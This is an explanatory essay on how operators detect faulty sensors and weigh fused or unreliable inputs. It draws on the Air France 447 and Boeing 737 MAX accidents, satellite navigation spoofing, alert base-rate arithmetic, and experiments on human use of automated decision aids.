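Early in the emergency, the crew of Lufthansa 1829 also checked the indicated airspeed without using an angle-of-attack sensor, by comparing it with a table of the pitch and engine power that should produce it. The values matched, so they knew the airspeed reading was correct and could look elsewhere for the fault.

On the night of 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes on Air France 447, an Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board, and caused false airspeed readings. According to BEA's final report, these lasted about a minute at most. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots could tell by comparing the displays that something was wrong, but not what the true speed was.

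The procedure for unreliable airspeed was designed for this problem. The pilots were to switch off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight directors, and set a pitch and thrust known to keep the aircraft safe. They could work out afterwards which reading, if any, to trust. This amounts to excluding airspeed and relying on the aircraft's attitude and engine power.

The co-pilots said that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. BEA pointed to the crew's startled reaction and lack of training in handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

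Two details of the accident are relevant to what a crew should be able to see. The flight directors stayed on, and their bars disappeared and came back several times. BEA thought the bars might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning was also misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

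The pilots had no direct display of the angle of attack, and BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring one. A display would have given the crew a measurement that didn't come from the blocked probes. They might not have used it, though, since they already had the attitude display and the altimeter and did not put the information together.

### Displays that make a fault visible as a broken pattern

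Pilots who compare airspeed with pitch and power are using a physical relation to test a sensor. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in the early 1990s, builds such relations into the display. The designer identifies the laws that the system must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and displays the measurements so that the operator can see whether they are consistent with those laws. Most research on this approach has concerned industrial plants.

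A water tank might have a meter on the inlet, another on the outlet and a gauge for the level. If 8 litres a minute flow in and 5 flow out, the tank must gain 3 litres a minute. The display might draw the two flows as bars above and below the tank and join them with a line whose slope shows how fast the level should rise. If the inlet pump slows to 5 litres a minute but its meter sticks at 8, the line still slopes while the level stays constant.

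The operator can see at once that something is wrong. The mismatch alone could mean a leak or a fault in the inlet meter, outlet meter or gauge. The pump's power consumption helps to narrow this down. If it corresponds to a flow of 5 litres a minute, the inlet meter is probably faulty. On an ordinary display with three separate numbers, the operator would have to remember how the readings are related and do the sums.

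The method depends on having enough sensors. Suppose the outlet has no meter, and the software fills the gap by subtracting the rise in level from the inflow. With the inlet meter stuck at 8 and the level steady, it calculates an outflow of 8 litres a minute, although the true figure is 5. The figures balance only because the software calculated the outflow from the other two. An operator who notices the high outflow will probably look for an open valve downstream.

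Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, tested this weakness on a simulated pasteurisation plant. He designed an ecological display and compared it with a conventional plant diagram that showed measured values as numbers. In one arrangement, dedicated sensors supplied the data for the physical relations, while in another, software derived those data from sensors elsewhere in the plant.

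Sensor failures did not harm the operators' control of the plant in steady running with either display. For diagnosis, the ecological display appeared to help when it had dedicated sensors, but with few sensors its performance fell more steeply than that of the conventional diagram. It was then slightly worse than the diagram, although the difference was not statistically significant. Reising also found that, even with distant sensors, the ecological display helped operators detect faults and reason about them, but they named the cause less accurately. On average, neither display was superior. Designers therefore need to choose the sensors and the display together, because a graphic that looks complete may be showing calculated values where the operator expects measurements.

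Noise seems to be less of a problem than missing instruments. In a simulation of a plant that pumps and heats water, experimenters gradually increased the random error in some sensors. Operators using an ecological display still reached their targets faster than those using another display, and had fewer and shorter swings around the target. Random errors make the displayed pattern fluctuate, but they don't shift it steadily in one direction as a stuck meter does.

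In an air traffic control experiment, sixteen students and staff of an aerospace faculty, none of them professional controllers, supervised software that advised on keeping simulated aircraft apart. For each aircraft, a diagram showed which combinations of speed and heading would lead to a conflict. The software drew the diagram from positions that the aircraft broadcast, while the map showed their radar positions, so the two could disagree. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

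Only half the participants could click on a conflict zone in the diagram to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point to an aircraft to highlight its zone. In complex traffic, this group identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error more often than the other eight participants. The statistical support is weak (p = 0.046, with small groups), and all participants knew that position errors could occur.

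Finding the fault did not reliably lead to the right action. Both groups accepted much of the wrong advice, and the difference in correct rejections was not significant. This was partly because participants could take manual control of an aircraft only after it had received advice, and some accepted the advice just to get control. Others noticed an error but thought the aircraft was off to one side of its track when it was actually behind, so they concluded that the advice was inefficient but safe.

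On such a display, an error of 7.5 nautical miles turns the conflict zone by at most about 8.5 degrees when seen from 50 miles away, and an observer would no longer notice it beyond that range. Controllers usually look about five minutes ahead, or roughly 40 miles at cruising speed, which leaves some margin, but overlapping zones in crowded traffic remove much of it.

### When satellite navigation can't be trusted

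Interference with satellite navigation suits deselection better than either of the two airline emergencies, because crews often know about it before take-off. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, so the receiver loses its position, while spoofing makes the receiver report a false position, altitude or time that appears valid. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the airlines' trade association IATA said in June 2025 that events in which aircraft lost the satellite signal had risen by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. That figure doesn't show how often crews received a false position.

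In the July 2024 revision of its safety bulletin on the subject, EASA tells operators to have crews watch for discrepancies between their equipment, check the aircraft's position against ground beacons near affected areas, and be ready to fly an arrival that doesn't need satellites. When to deselect the receiver depends on the aircraft type and the manufacturer's procedure. The type matters because some aircraft keep a purely inertial position, calculated from accelerometers and gyroscopes, alongside one that satellite data continually correct. Their crews can return to the inertial position, which false satellite data have not affected. On other aircraft, a false satellite position may already have affected the estimate the crew would fall back on.

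Timing also matters. A crew that deselects the satellite receiver before entering an area of spoofing keeps false data out of the position estimate, but the estimate then drifts because small errors in the inertial system build up. If the error grows by one nautical mile an hour, the estimate will be three nautical miles off after three hours without satellite navigation, unless ground beacons correct it. An error of that size may be tolerable in cruise, but not on an approach between mountains.

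A single bad input can cause a false terrain warning. The warning computer compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground ahead. If a spoofer falsifies the position or lowers the satellite altitude, the computer can issue a pull-up warning when there is nothing to hit. Pilots at 36,000 feet know that the warning must be false, since no mountain reaches 30,000 feet. But at 8,000 feet, at night and near high ground, they can't tell, so the safe response is to climb first and investigate later.

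Many aircraft let the crew switch off the look-ahead part of this system and keep the older warnings, which use a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly beneath. This control is well designed because it removes the function that depends on satellites and leaves one that doesn't. But switching off the look-ahead function also removes the earliest warning of a mountain ahead, so a crew that does this in cruise has to remember to restore it before descending. Switching it back on needs as much care as switching it off, because a receiver may keep a false position or time after the aircraft has left the affected area.

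### The objection that separate sources add work

Scanning six sources at two seconds each takes twelve seconds. In the simulated approach to a port, the boat covered 100 metres in about six seconds. A watch officer who had to compare every source before acting would act too late and neglect other duties.

Experiments partly support this objection. In a simulator, operators dealt with malfunctions faster and more accurately, and reported less workload, when software diagnosed the fault for them. This saved about 19 seconds on average, and the benefits were most noticeable when operators had several malfunctions to manage. In the air traffic experiment, participants who could highlight the links between aircraft and conflict zones opened more diagrams and took longer to respond when traffic was simple and there was a fault, but they did not rate their workload higher than the other group did.

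Combining the sources on one display does not always save time. In a simulation of a coal-fired power station with 402 variables, operators detected faults fastest on the display that integrated the data least, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately on the one that integrated the data most. A plain set of readings may make an odd one easier to spot, while understanding the cause requires seeing how the readings relate.

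A sensible design would therefore show the fused estimate by default and let the operator open the separate sources when needed. Operators can do most of the thinking before an emergency. A crew that expects jamming can agree before take-off when to deselect the receiver, what they will lose by doing so and how they will check the signal before using it again. Following that plan in flight takes far less attention than working it out there.

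Practice with the remaining instruments also matters, because operators who have learned to rely on one instrument find it hard to switch to a backup when it fails. But operators have to suspect the fused estimate before they open the sources behind it, and a track that has drifted smoothly to the wrong place gives them little reason for suspicion. Training is unlikely to solve this problem completely.

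## The case for a fused picture that reports the quality of its inputs

Showing the apparent quality of the inputs alongside the fused estimate can give an operator a reason to doubt a track that looks normal. The software still weighs the readings and combines them into one estimate. In the earlier example, where sensor A read 100 m and sensor B read 106 m, the screen might show 101 m with a note that the sensors differ by 6 m, 2.7 times the gap expected from their stated errors.

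A fused picture that reports the quality of its inputs divides the work sensibly. The software does the arithmetic, and the operator can turn to outside knowledge and the separate sources only when something looks doubtful. But this depends on the quality figures getting worse when the inputs do, which often doesn't happen.

### Estimated error

The most common measure of quality is the estimated error of the fused value. A display can show it as a band around a line on a graph, or as an ellipse around a position on a map. Suppose the error in a ship's estimated position has a standard deviation of 10 m east-west and 30 m north-south. An ellipse that extends 10 m and 30 m from the centre contains the true position only 39 per cent of the time, because both errors must be small together. To contain it 95 per cent of the time, the ellipse must extend 2.45 times as far, to 24 m and 73 m. An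 operator who doesn't know which convention the designer chose could misjudge the error by more than a factor of two.

The size of the ellipse comes from the standard deviations on file. In the basic Kalman filter, the variance formula doesn't include the readings. The fused estimate from A and B has a standard deviation of 0.89 m whether B reads 101 m or 106 m, so a spoofed position that passes the gate produces the same small ellipse as a genuine one.

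Some systems use error estimates that the sensor itself supplies, which can be worse. A satellite receiver usually estimates its error from the strength of the signals and the arrangement of the satellites, so a spoofer that imitates strong signals from well-placed satellites can make the receiver report a small error when its position is wrong. A system could instead estimate a sensor's error from the scatter of its recent readings, but a frozen sensor's readings don't scatter, so the system would estimate its error as zero.

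A fusion system can widen its stated error when its inputs disagree. Suppose sensor A, with a standard deviation of 1 m, reads 1.2 m from the fused estimate, and sensor B, with a standard deviation of 2 m, reads 4.8 m from it. Squaring these residuals, dividing each by its sensor's variance and adding the results gives 1.44 + 5.76 = 7.2, where ordinary noise would give about 1. Multiplying the fused estimate's standard deviation by the square root of 7.2 raises it from 0.89 m to 2.4 m. Particle physicists do much the same when they average conflicting measurements. This method doesn't help when the faulty sensors agree with each other.

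### Age and self-test status

To show the age of a reading, the software subtracts the time of measurement from the current time. A position that is 12 seconds old is fine for a ship at anchor but nearly useless for a speedboat, which at 15 m per second could be 180 m from where the sensor last detected it. Showing how far the object could have moved may therefore be more helpful than showing the reading's age.

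The age of a reading is a good indicator of a dropout. But it doesn't reveal a frozen sensor that keeps sending the same value with a new time stamp, or any delay before the reading is stamped. If a data link stamps messages when they arrive, for example, stale data will look fresh.

A self-test can find a broken wire, a power failure or an output outside the possible range. It rarely raises a false alarm, but it checks the condition of the instrument more than the accuracy of the measurement. A vane stuck at 4.2 degrees can have sound circuits and a plausible output, and so pass. Even the manufacturer's examination didn't explain the frozen vanes on the A321 over Spain, so a self-test probably couldn't have reported anything useful.

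### Disagreement and origin

Comparing two sources can expose faults that neither source's self-test would find. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes several such comparisons on the Boeing 737 MAX. The message IAS DISAGREE appears when the two pilots' airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots, and ALT DISAGREE appears when their altitudes differ by more than 200 feet. Both differences must last more than 5 seconds. As usual with two sources, these comparisons don't identify which reading is wrong, and they miss common-cause failures.

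A display can also list the sources of each track, preferably with their weights. Without the weights, a position based on satellites and radar might seem to have two independent supports even though the satellite receiver has 99.6 per cent of the weight, as in the earlier example of the spoofed ship. Knowing the sources also matters in networks, because if one ship sends a track to another, which fuses it and sends it back, the first ship may count its own measurement twice.

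The KNKT investigated a similar case, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX that crashed off Java in October 2018. When the two pilots' instruments disagreed, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. The controller's figure came from the aircraft's own transmissions, so it could not show which instrument was right. A label giving the figure's origin would have shown that it was not an independent check, though such a label cannot show whether a source is correct.

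### Learned confidence scores

A trained network can attach a score to each classification or to each part of an image. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the objects that score 0.9 have the right label. Designers check this by comparing scores with known answers.

A confidence score that is well calibrated on average can be badly calibrated when it matters. Suppose a system assigns 0.9 confidence to its labels for 1,000 objects, 900 seen in clear weather and 100 in fog. If 837 of the clear-weather labels and 63 of the fog labels are correct, the total is 900 and the score looks perfectly calibrated. In fog, though, the operator sees 90 per cent confidence in labels that are right 63 per cent of the time.

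A fault or deception missing from the training data can also receive a high score. A clean false signal may resemble good data more closely than a noisy genuine one does. High confidence from any of these methods may therefore mean very little when a sensor is spoofed or frozen.

### Numbers, faded symbols and alarms

A number beside a track is precise, but the operator has to read it and remember what it means, whereas shading can be understood at a glance. Some designs fade a symbol as its data age or its confidence falls, so that well-supported tracks stand out. This is a poor choice when the doubtful track is the dangerous one, because a fast aircraft that only one sensor has detected would appear faint. A dashed outline marks doubt without hiding the symbol. Fading also doesn't show whether the data are old, in which case the operator should get new data, or whether the sources conflict,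 in which case the operator should compare them.

The most drastic option is to remove the value. On the 737 MAX, an amber flag replaces the airspeed or altitude when the computer that supplies it marks the data as invalid. The pilot then can't use the bad number by mistake, but this method suits only faults that the software can identify with near certainty. When a fault is less certain, a disagreement alert leaves both values visible. Graded alarms use different colours and sounds for several levels of urgency.

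Official guidance broadly supports reporting the quality of inputs. Under the International Maritime Organization's 2004 standard, ships' navigation displays should show the source and validity of information and, where possible, its integrity. Displays that use colour should mark doubtful data in yellow and invalid data in red. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's control-room guidelines recommend indicating whether a critical value is valid, invalid or unvalidated. US certification rules for airliners sort alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories by how soon the crew must respond, and require designers to limit the effects of false alerts.

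Guidance for remote ship operation is less settled. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a voluntary international code that was due for adoption in May 2026. The draft it discusses covers human factors in broad terms, such as system design and connectivity. The paper's own proposals, based on 100 studies, include collision-risk displays on the chart, a record of the navigation rule behind each decision, and software that adjusts the amount of explanation to the operator's state. It also describes operators who stay on standby until the ship's system requests help. An operator called in this way hasn't watched the track develop, and would presumably need to see at handover which inputs were in doubt and for how long.

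### Why most sensor alerts can be false

Suppose a sensor is faulty in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alert catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds in 1 per cent of checks on a healthy sensor. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, of which the alert catches 99. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9 per cent, are real.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of an alert when the sensor is faulty divided by the probability when it is healthy. Here that is 99 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 99. Before the alert, the odds of a fault are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 99 gives 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. The alert is strong evidence of a fault, but faults are so rare that one is still unlikely after an alert.

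The absence of an alert is much more informative than an alert. Only one of the 98,902 checks without an alert involves a fault, so an operator who sees no alert can be quite confident that there is no fault, provided the alert is working.

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the limit at which the alert sounds. Assume that the quantity it monitors follows a bell curve, with the same spread for healthy and faulty sensors but a higher average for faulty ones. For the alert above, the two averages must be 4.65 standard deviations apart. This distance is the alert's sensitivity, or d′. Moving the limit doesn't change d′, but it changes the mix of errors, shown here for 100,000 checks:

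| Limit, in standard deviations above the healthy average | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| 3.1 | 94 | 100 | 48.5% |
| 3.7 | 82 | 10 | 89.2% |

The highest limit makes the alert believable but misses 18 faults instead of one. Graded alarms can avoid this choice by showing a quiet advisory at 2.3 standard deviations and an urgent caution at 3.7. About nine in ten cautions are then real. But the cases that reach only the advisory level consist of 989 false alarms and about 17 real faults, so fewer than 2 per cent of them are real. An advisory like this should require almost nothing of operators, who may well stop reading it.

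Designers can also require two checks in a row to exceed the lowest limit before issuing an alert. If the noise in one check is independent of the noise in the next, this still catches 98 per cent of faults, and false alarms fall to 10. In practice, gusts and turns disturb several checks in succession, so designers have to delay the warning further.

The right limit also depends on where the sensor is. If an aircraft enters an area where 1 check in 20 involves a faulty satellite position, the original alert is real 84 per cent of the time. A display could use a lower limit in such areas. An operator who has heard about the interference can also adjust by taking the alert more seriously.

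### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they affected how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, and operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it used only the vane on its own side. Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" failure, less serious than "hazardous", and a major failure didn't require a second sensor. KNKT considers this classification mistaken. Boeing hadn't simulated a false vane reading, and its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one because they assumed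 pilots would fully correct each one.

In late October 2018 the left angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX began to fail in cold air. The self-test caught the failure, warning flags replaced the captain's speed and altitude, and the maintenance system recorded that the vane's signal was out of range. On 28 October an engineer fitted a replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high. The system accepted these readings as valid, so the captain's display showed wrong values instead of warning flags.

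On the flight to Jakarta that night, a stall warning lasted from lift-off to landing. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until, after about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the crew turned off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They then flew on to Jakarta. The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with another crew, who didn't find this solution. All 189 people on board died.

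The 737 MAX was supposed to show the message AOA DISAGREE when its angle-of-attack vanes differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The low base rate of sensor failures helps explain why a designer might want a limit that seems so wide. According to KNKT, Boeing had counted 25 false or genuine stall warnings around take-off, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. If a disagreement alert appeared falsely even once per million hours, false alerts would outnumber those events by about ten to one.

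The 21-degree difference was well above the limit, but no message appeared on either flight. The message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial, which Lion Air had not chosen.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* traces the defect to a repair of another quality indicator. In May 2015 Boeing told its software supplier that AOA DISAGREE could appear together with a flag meaning one side had no valid vane data, in which case the two sides could not be meaningfully compared. The supplier changed the software to check that the dial was on the display before showing the message. Boeing tested and accepted the change in July but did not notice that it had disabled the message on every aircraft without the dial, more than 80 per cent of the fleet.

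Boeing discovered this in August 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and postponed the repair until 2020. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A year later, the manual it supplied to Lion Air still described a working alert, so pilots could take the absence of the message as evidence that the vanes agreed. In the worked example, getting no message from a working alert cuts the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 99,000, but if the alert is disconnected, the chance stays the same.

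Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained that the message wasn't critical to safety. Its procedure gave the crew no action to take and only reminded them that airspeed and altitude might be wrong. Boeing and the FAA were partly right about the message's value in the cockpit. It would have appeared at least 10 seconds after lift-off, when the crew also had the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude messages to deal with. It would have shown them that at least one vane was wrong, which could have explained a stall warning in nearly level flight at a fairly high speed, but not which vane was wrong or that MCAS was using it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so even a crew that understood the message would have had to work out the connection with the stabiliser themselves.

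The alert would probably have been more useful on the ground than in flight. After landing in Jakarta, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages and a warning light, but not the stall warning or the trouble with the stabiliser. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. The troubleshooting steps for the two messages didn't include checking the vanes' values, so they couldn't have revealed the bias. The steps for AOA DISAGREE do include that check, and KNKT concludes that the captain would most likely have reported the message if it had appeared. The alert could therefore have kept the aircraft on the ground the next morning, even though it gave the pilots nothing to do.

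### Disagreement checks after the redesign

A second 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019 after another false vane reading. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and the AOA DISAGREE message as the fifth. The agency required new flight-control software and a disagreement alert that works on every aircraft, whether or not it has an angle-of-attack dial.

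Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* reports that MCAS no longer uses the vanes if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the software then deactivates MCAS and the related speed trim function, and the aircraft can fly without either. This is a better use of a disagreement check than a cockpit message alone. The software can't tell which of two vanes is faulty, but if it can safely turn off the function that depends on them, neither it nor the pilots have to identify the fault first.

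The next change adds a third estimate of the angle of attack. A US law requires it in stages once the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version of the 737 MAX (Federal Register, 2025). One year after certification, newly built 737 MAX aircraft must have a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. Two years later, the requirement extends to all 737 MAX aircraft in operation. Boeing announced in July that it had finished the planned flight tests, including those of the new system (*737-10 completes final certification flight*, 2026). If the software can calculate the third value without using the vanes, that value could also reveal when two vanes have frozen at the same angle.

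## Do people discount an input they know to be unreliable?

An operator may learn from a display, a warning before departure or long experience with the equipment that an input is doubtful. That knowledge helps only if the operator gives the input about the right weight. Experiments in which people know a source's reliability in advance test this step by itself. They suggest that people discount unreliable sources, but often not enough, and that they often give reliable sources too little weight.

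### What an unreliable report is worth

Suppose a ship's officer is deciding whether a distant boat is hostile or civilian. 80 per cent of hostile boats turn towards the ship, but only 20 per cent of civilian ones do. If the officer sees the boat turn towards the ship, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so the odds that the boat is hostile quadruple.

Now suppose the officer can't see the boat and has only a report of a turn, from a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the boat is hostile, the probability of this report is 0.62, the sum of the probability that it turned and the sensor was right (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) and the probability that it held its course and the sensor was wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). For a civilian boat, the probability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. If the sensor is right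 only half the time, the ratio is 1 and the report is not evidence either way. If it is right 30 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 0.6, and a reported turn is evidence that the boat is civilian.

A tempting shortcut is to multiply the original ratio by the reliability. This gives 2.8 at 70 per cent and 2 at 50 per cent, so a sensor no better than a coin toss would still double the odds. The shortcut ignores the chance that the boat did the opposite of what the sensor reported. It goes wrong most badly with strong evidence, such as a manoeuvre that 95 per cent of hostile boats make and only 5 per cent of civilian ones, which has a ratio of 19:

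| Reliability of the report | Ratio of 4, correct discount | Ratio of 4, multiplied | Ratio of 19, correct discount | Ratio of 19, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 17.1 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

A sensor's reliability limits the correct likelihood ratio for its report. If the sensor is right 70 per cent of the time, the ratio can't exceed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, however strong the evidence would be if the manoeuvre were known to have happened. This limit falls as the source gets less reliable, so it hardly matters what a very poor source reports.

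The calculation also assumes that a sensor in error reports the opposite of the truth. If a sensor instead misses 30 per cent of turns but never reports a false one, its report of a turn keeps the full ratio of 4, and only the absence of a report needs discounting. An operator told that a sensor is "70 per cent reliable" therefore also needs to know how it fails.

### The image interpreters and the lying agents

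In the early 1970s the US Army expected new tactical computers to bring its intelligence analysts far more data of doubtful quality. Analysts short of time often threw such data away. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, tested how 22 enlisted men who had just finished training as image interpreters would use such data if they had to.

Each man solved 60 problems, each with two urns of 100 balls. One urn held 95, 90, 85 or 75 red balls and the rest blue, and the other had the colours reversed. The men were to imagine that someone had tossed a coin to pick an urn, then drawn five balls from it, replacing each before drawing the next. An agent then reported the colours, and the men were told that this agent was truthful 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the time. They chose the likelier urn and wrote down the odds in its favour.

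The men picked the more likely urn in all but one of the 1,320 cases. They also gave lower odds with each step down in reliability, so they clearly did discount unreliable input. Johnson excluded one man, who had given odds below 1 against the instructions, and compared the other 21 men's odds with the correct ones. On the whole, the men were too cautious. But the less reliable the agent was, the higher their odds were relative to the correct ones, and when the agent told the truth only 60 per cent of the time, their odds were generally too high.

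Twenty of the 21 described the same method. They multiplied the odds for a single ball by the difference between the numbers of red and blue balls reported, and then by the agent's reliability. In one problem, each urn had 90 balls of one colour, and an agent of 70 per cent reliability reported four red balls and one blue. The odds for one ball are 9 and the difference is 3, so the method gives 9 × 3 × 0.7 = 18.9.

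To find the correct odds, one has to discount each ball first. At 70 per cent reliability the ratio for one ball falls from 9 to 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. The blue ball cancels one of the red ones, and the ratios of the remaining three multiply, which gives 1.94 × 1.94 × 1.94 = 7.3. The same two calculations at the other levels of reliability explain much of what Johnson saw:

| Agent's reliability | Correct odds | Odds by the men's method |
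|---|---|---|
| 100% | 729 | 27 |
| 90% | 95 | 24 |
| 80% | 23 | 22 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 19 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 16 |

The method has two errors with opposite effects. It multiplies by the number of balls instead of multiplying the ratios together, which makes the odds for a truthful agent much too low. It then multiplies those odds by the agent's reliability, which reduces them far too little as the agent becomes less reliable. In this problem, the errors happen to cancel when reliability is about 80 per cent.

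The men's answers followed their stated method only roughly. A man's odds had an average correlation of 0.31 with the correct odds and 0.65 with the odds that the stated method would give. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Johnson multiplied each man's own odds for the truthful agent by the reliability. So the men judged the balls differently, but most of them treated reliability as a simple multiplier. College mathematics made no discernible difference.

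Johnson suggested having analysts list what else might have happened besides the reported event, to remind them of the cases the multiplier leaves out. He also suggested leaving the calculation to a computer. An operator would then only need to judge how often a source is right. For a source judged right about 70 per cent of the time, the software would turn a ratio of 4 into 1.6. Leaving the arithmetic to software fits the evidence well, because that is where the men made their errors. But Johnson told them the reliabilities, so his study doesn't show how well an operator could estimate them.

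The pattern isn't confined to urns. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too strongly to weak evidence and too weakly to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The paper's explanation is that people have an imprecise sense of how informative a signal is. Someone who can't tell whether evidence is weak or strong may well treat it as middling. If this also explains how Johnson's men responded, teaching them the right formula would help less than one might hope, since they would still misjudge the numbers that go into it.

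### Combining one's own judgement with an aid's

The image interpreters had only the agent's report, but operators usually also have their own impression to weigh against the machine's report. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how well people do this.

The participants, recruited at Flinders University in Australia, looked at squares of orange and blue dots and decided which colour was more common. The split was about 52 to 48, so the task was hard. In half of the main trials, an automated aid gave its answer first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own decision had been correct. The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants.

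The best a person and an aid can do together follows from their separate sensitivities. Suppose each has evidence with a noise of one standard deviation, so that d′ is the distance between its average for orange and its average for blue. If their errors are independent, the best rule multiplies each one's evidence by its own d′ and adds the results. The distance between the two averages is then the sum of the squared sensitivities, and the standard deviation of the noise is the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives

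team d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²)

A person who is much less accurate than an automated aid can improve on it only slightly, but can make the team much less accurate than the aid alone. An aid that is right 93 per cent of the time has a d′ of about 2.95. A person with a d′ of 1, who is right 69 per cent of the time, could raise this to 3.11 at best, so always deferring to the aid is nearly as good. If they settle each disagreement by tossing a coin, the team is right 81 per cent of the time, halfway between their individual rates, and its d′ drops to 1.76.

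Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' sensitivity with the sensitivity that seven such rules predict. The last column below gives each rule's average difference between predicted and observed sensitivity across all three experiments.

| Rule | How the team decides | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds both sets of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
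| Uniform weighting | Adds both sets of evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Optimal threshold shift | The person demands less evidence for the colour the aid names, by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| Either is enough | Answers "orange" if the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Whichever of the two is more sensitive makes every decision | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | The person follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
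| Coin flip | A coin settles each disagreement | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, about a third of the 1.54 that optimal use would have added. They would have done better by always going with the more sensitive of the two, themselves or the aid. For most participants, that would have meant following the aid every time.

Probability matching came closest to the participants' overall performance, but they probably weren't using it. It would have meant following the aid in 93 per cent of disagreements, which would have biased them much more towards the aid's answers than they were. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that participants moved their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, by 0.54 to 0.60 standard deviations, about half of the ideal 1.19.

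Another explanation fitted the data equally well. Each participant might have given way to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they were of their own answer. Bartlett and McCarley doubt this because that share would have to be spread evenly across people, from never to always. The difference matters outside the laboratory because an operator who gives way in a fixed share of cases will overrule the machine as readily on a vague impression as on strong evidence. An operator who adjusts too little will still overrule it mostly when their own evidence is strong, which is often sensible.

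In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14". Given how the experimenters generated these scores, the likelihood ratio is e raised to three times the score. A score of 2.14 means odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid is right, while a score of 0.1 means a 57 per cent chance. Participants could have used this information even with a crude rule, such as obeying high scores and ignoring low ones. Yet the aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with scores and by 0.55 in the one without, so participants seem to have ignored the scores. The 0.58 came from the experiment that also awarded points for correct answers, but it was too close to 0.48 to show that points helped.

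Participants knew that a higher score made the aid more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. That doesn't fully explain their inefficient performance, because *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) found performance just as inefficient when the aid displayed its confidence in other forms, including likelihood ratios and words.

### Better aids, worse use

A follow-up, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021), varied the aid's reliability. Aids that were right 85 or 96 per cent of the time improved people's decisions, but one that was right 60 per cent of the time did not. Measured against the best possible result, however, people used the 60 per cent aid almost perfectly and the better aids very inefficiently.

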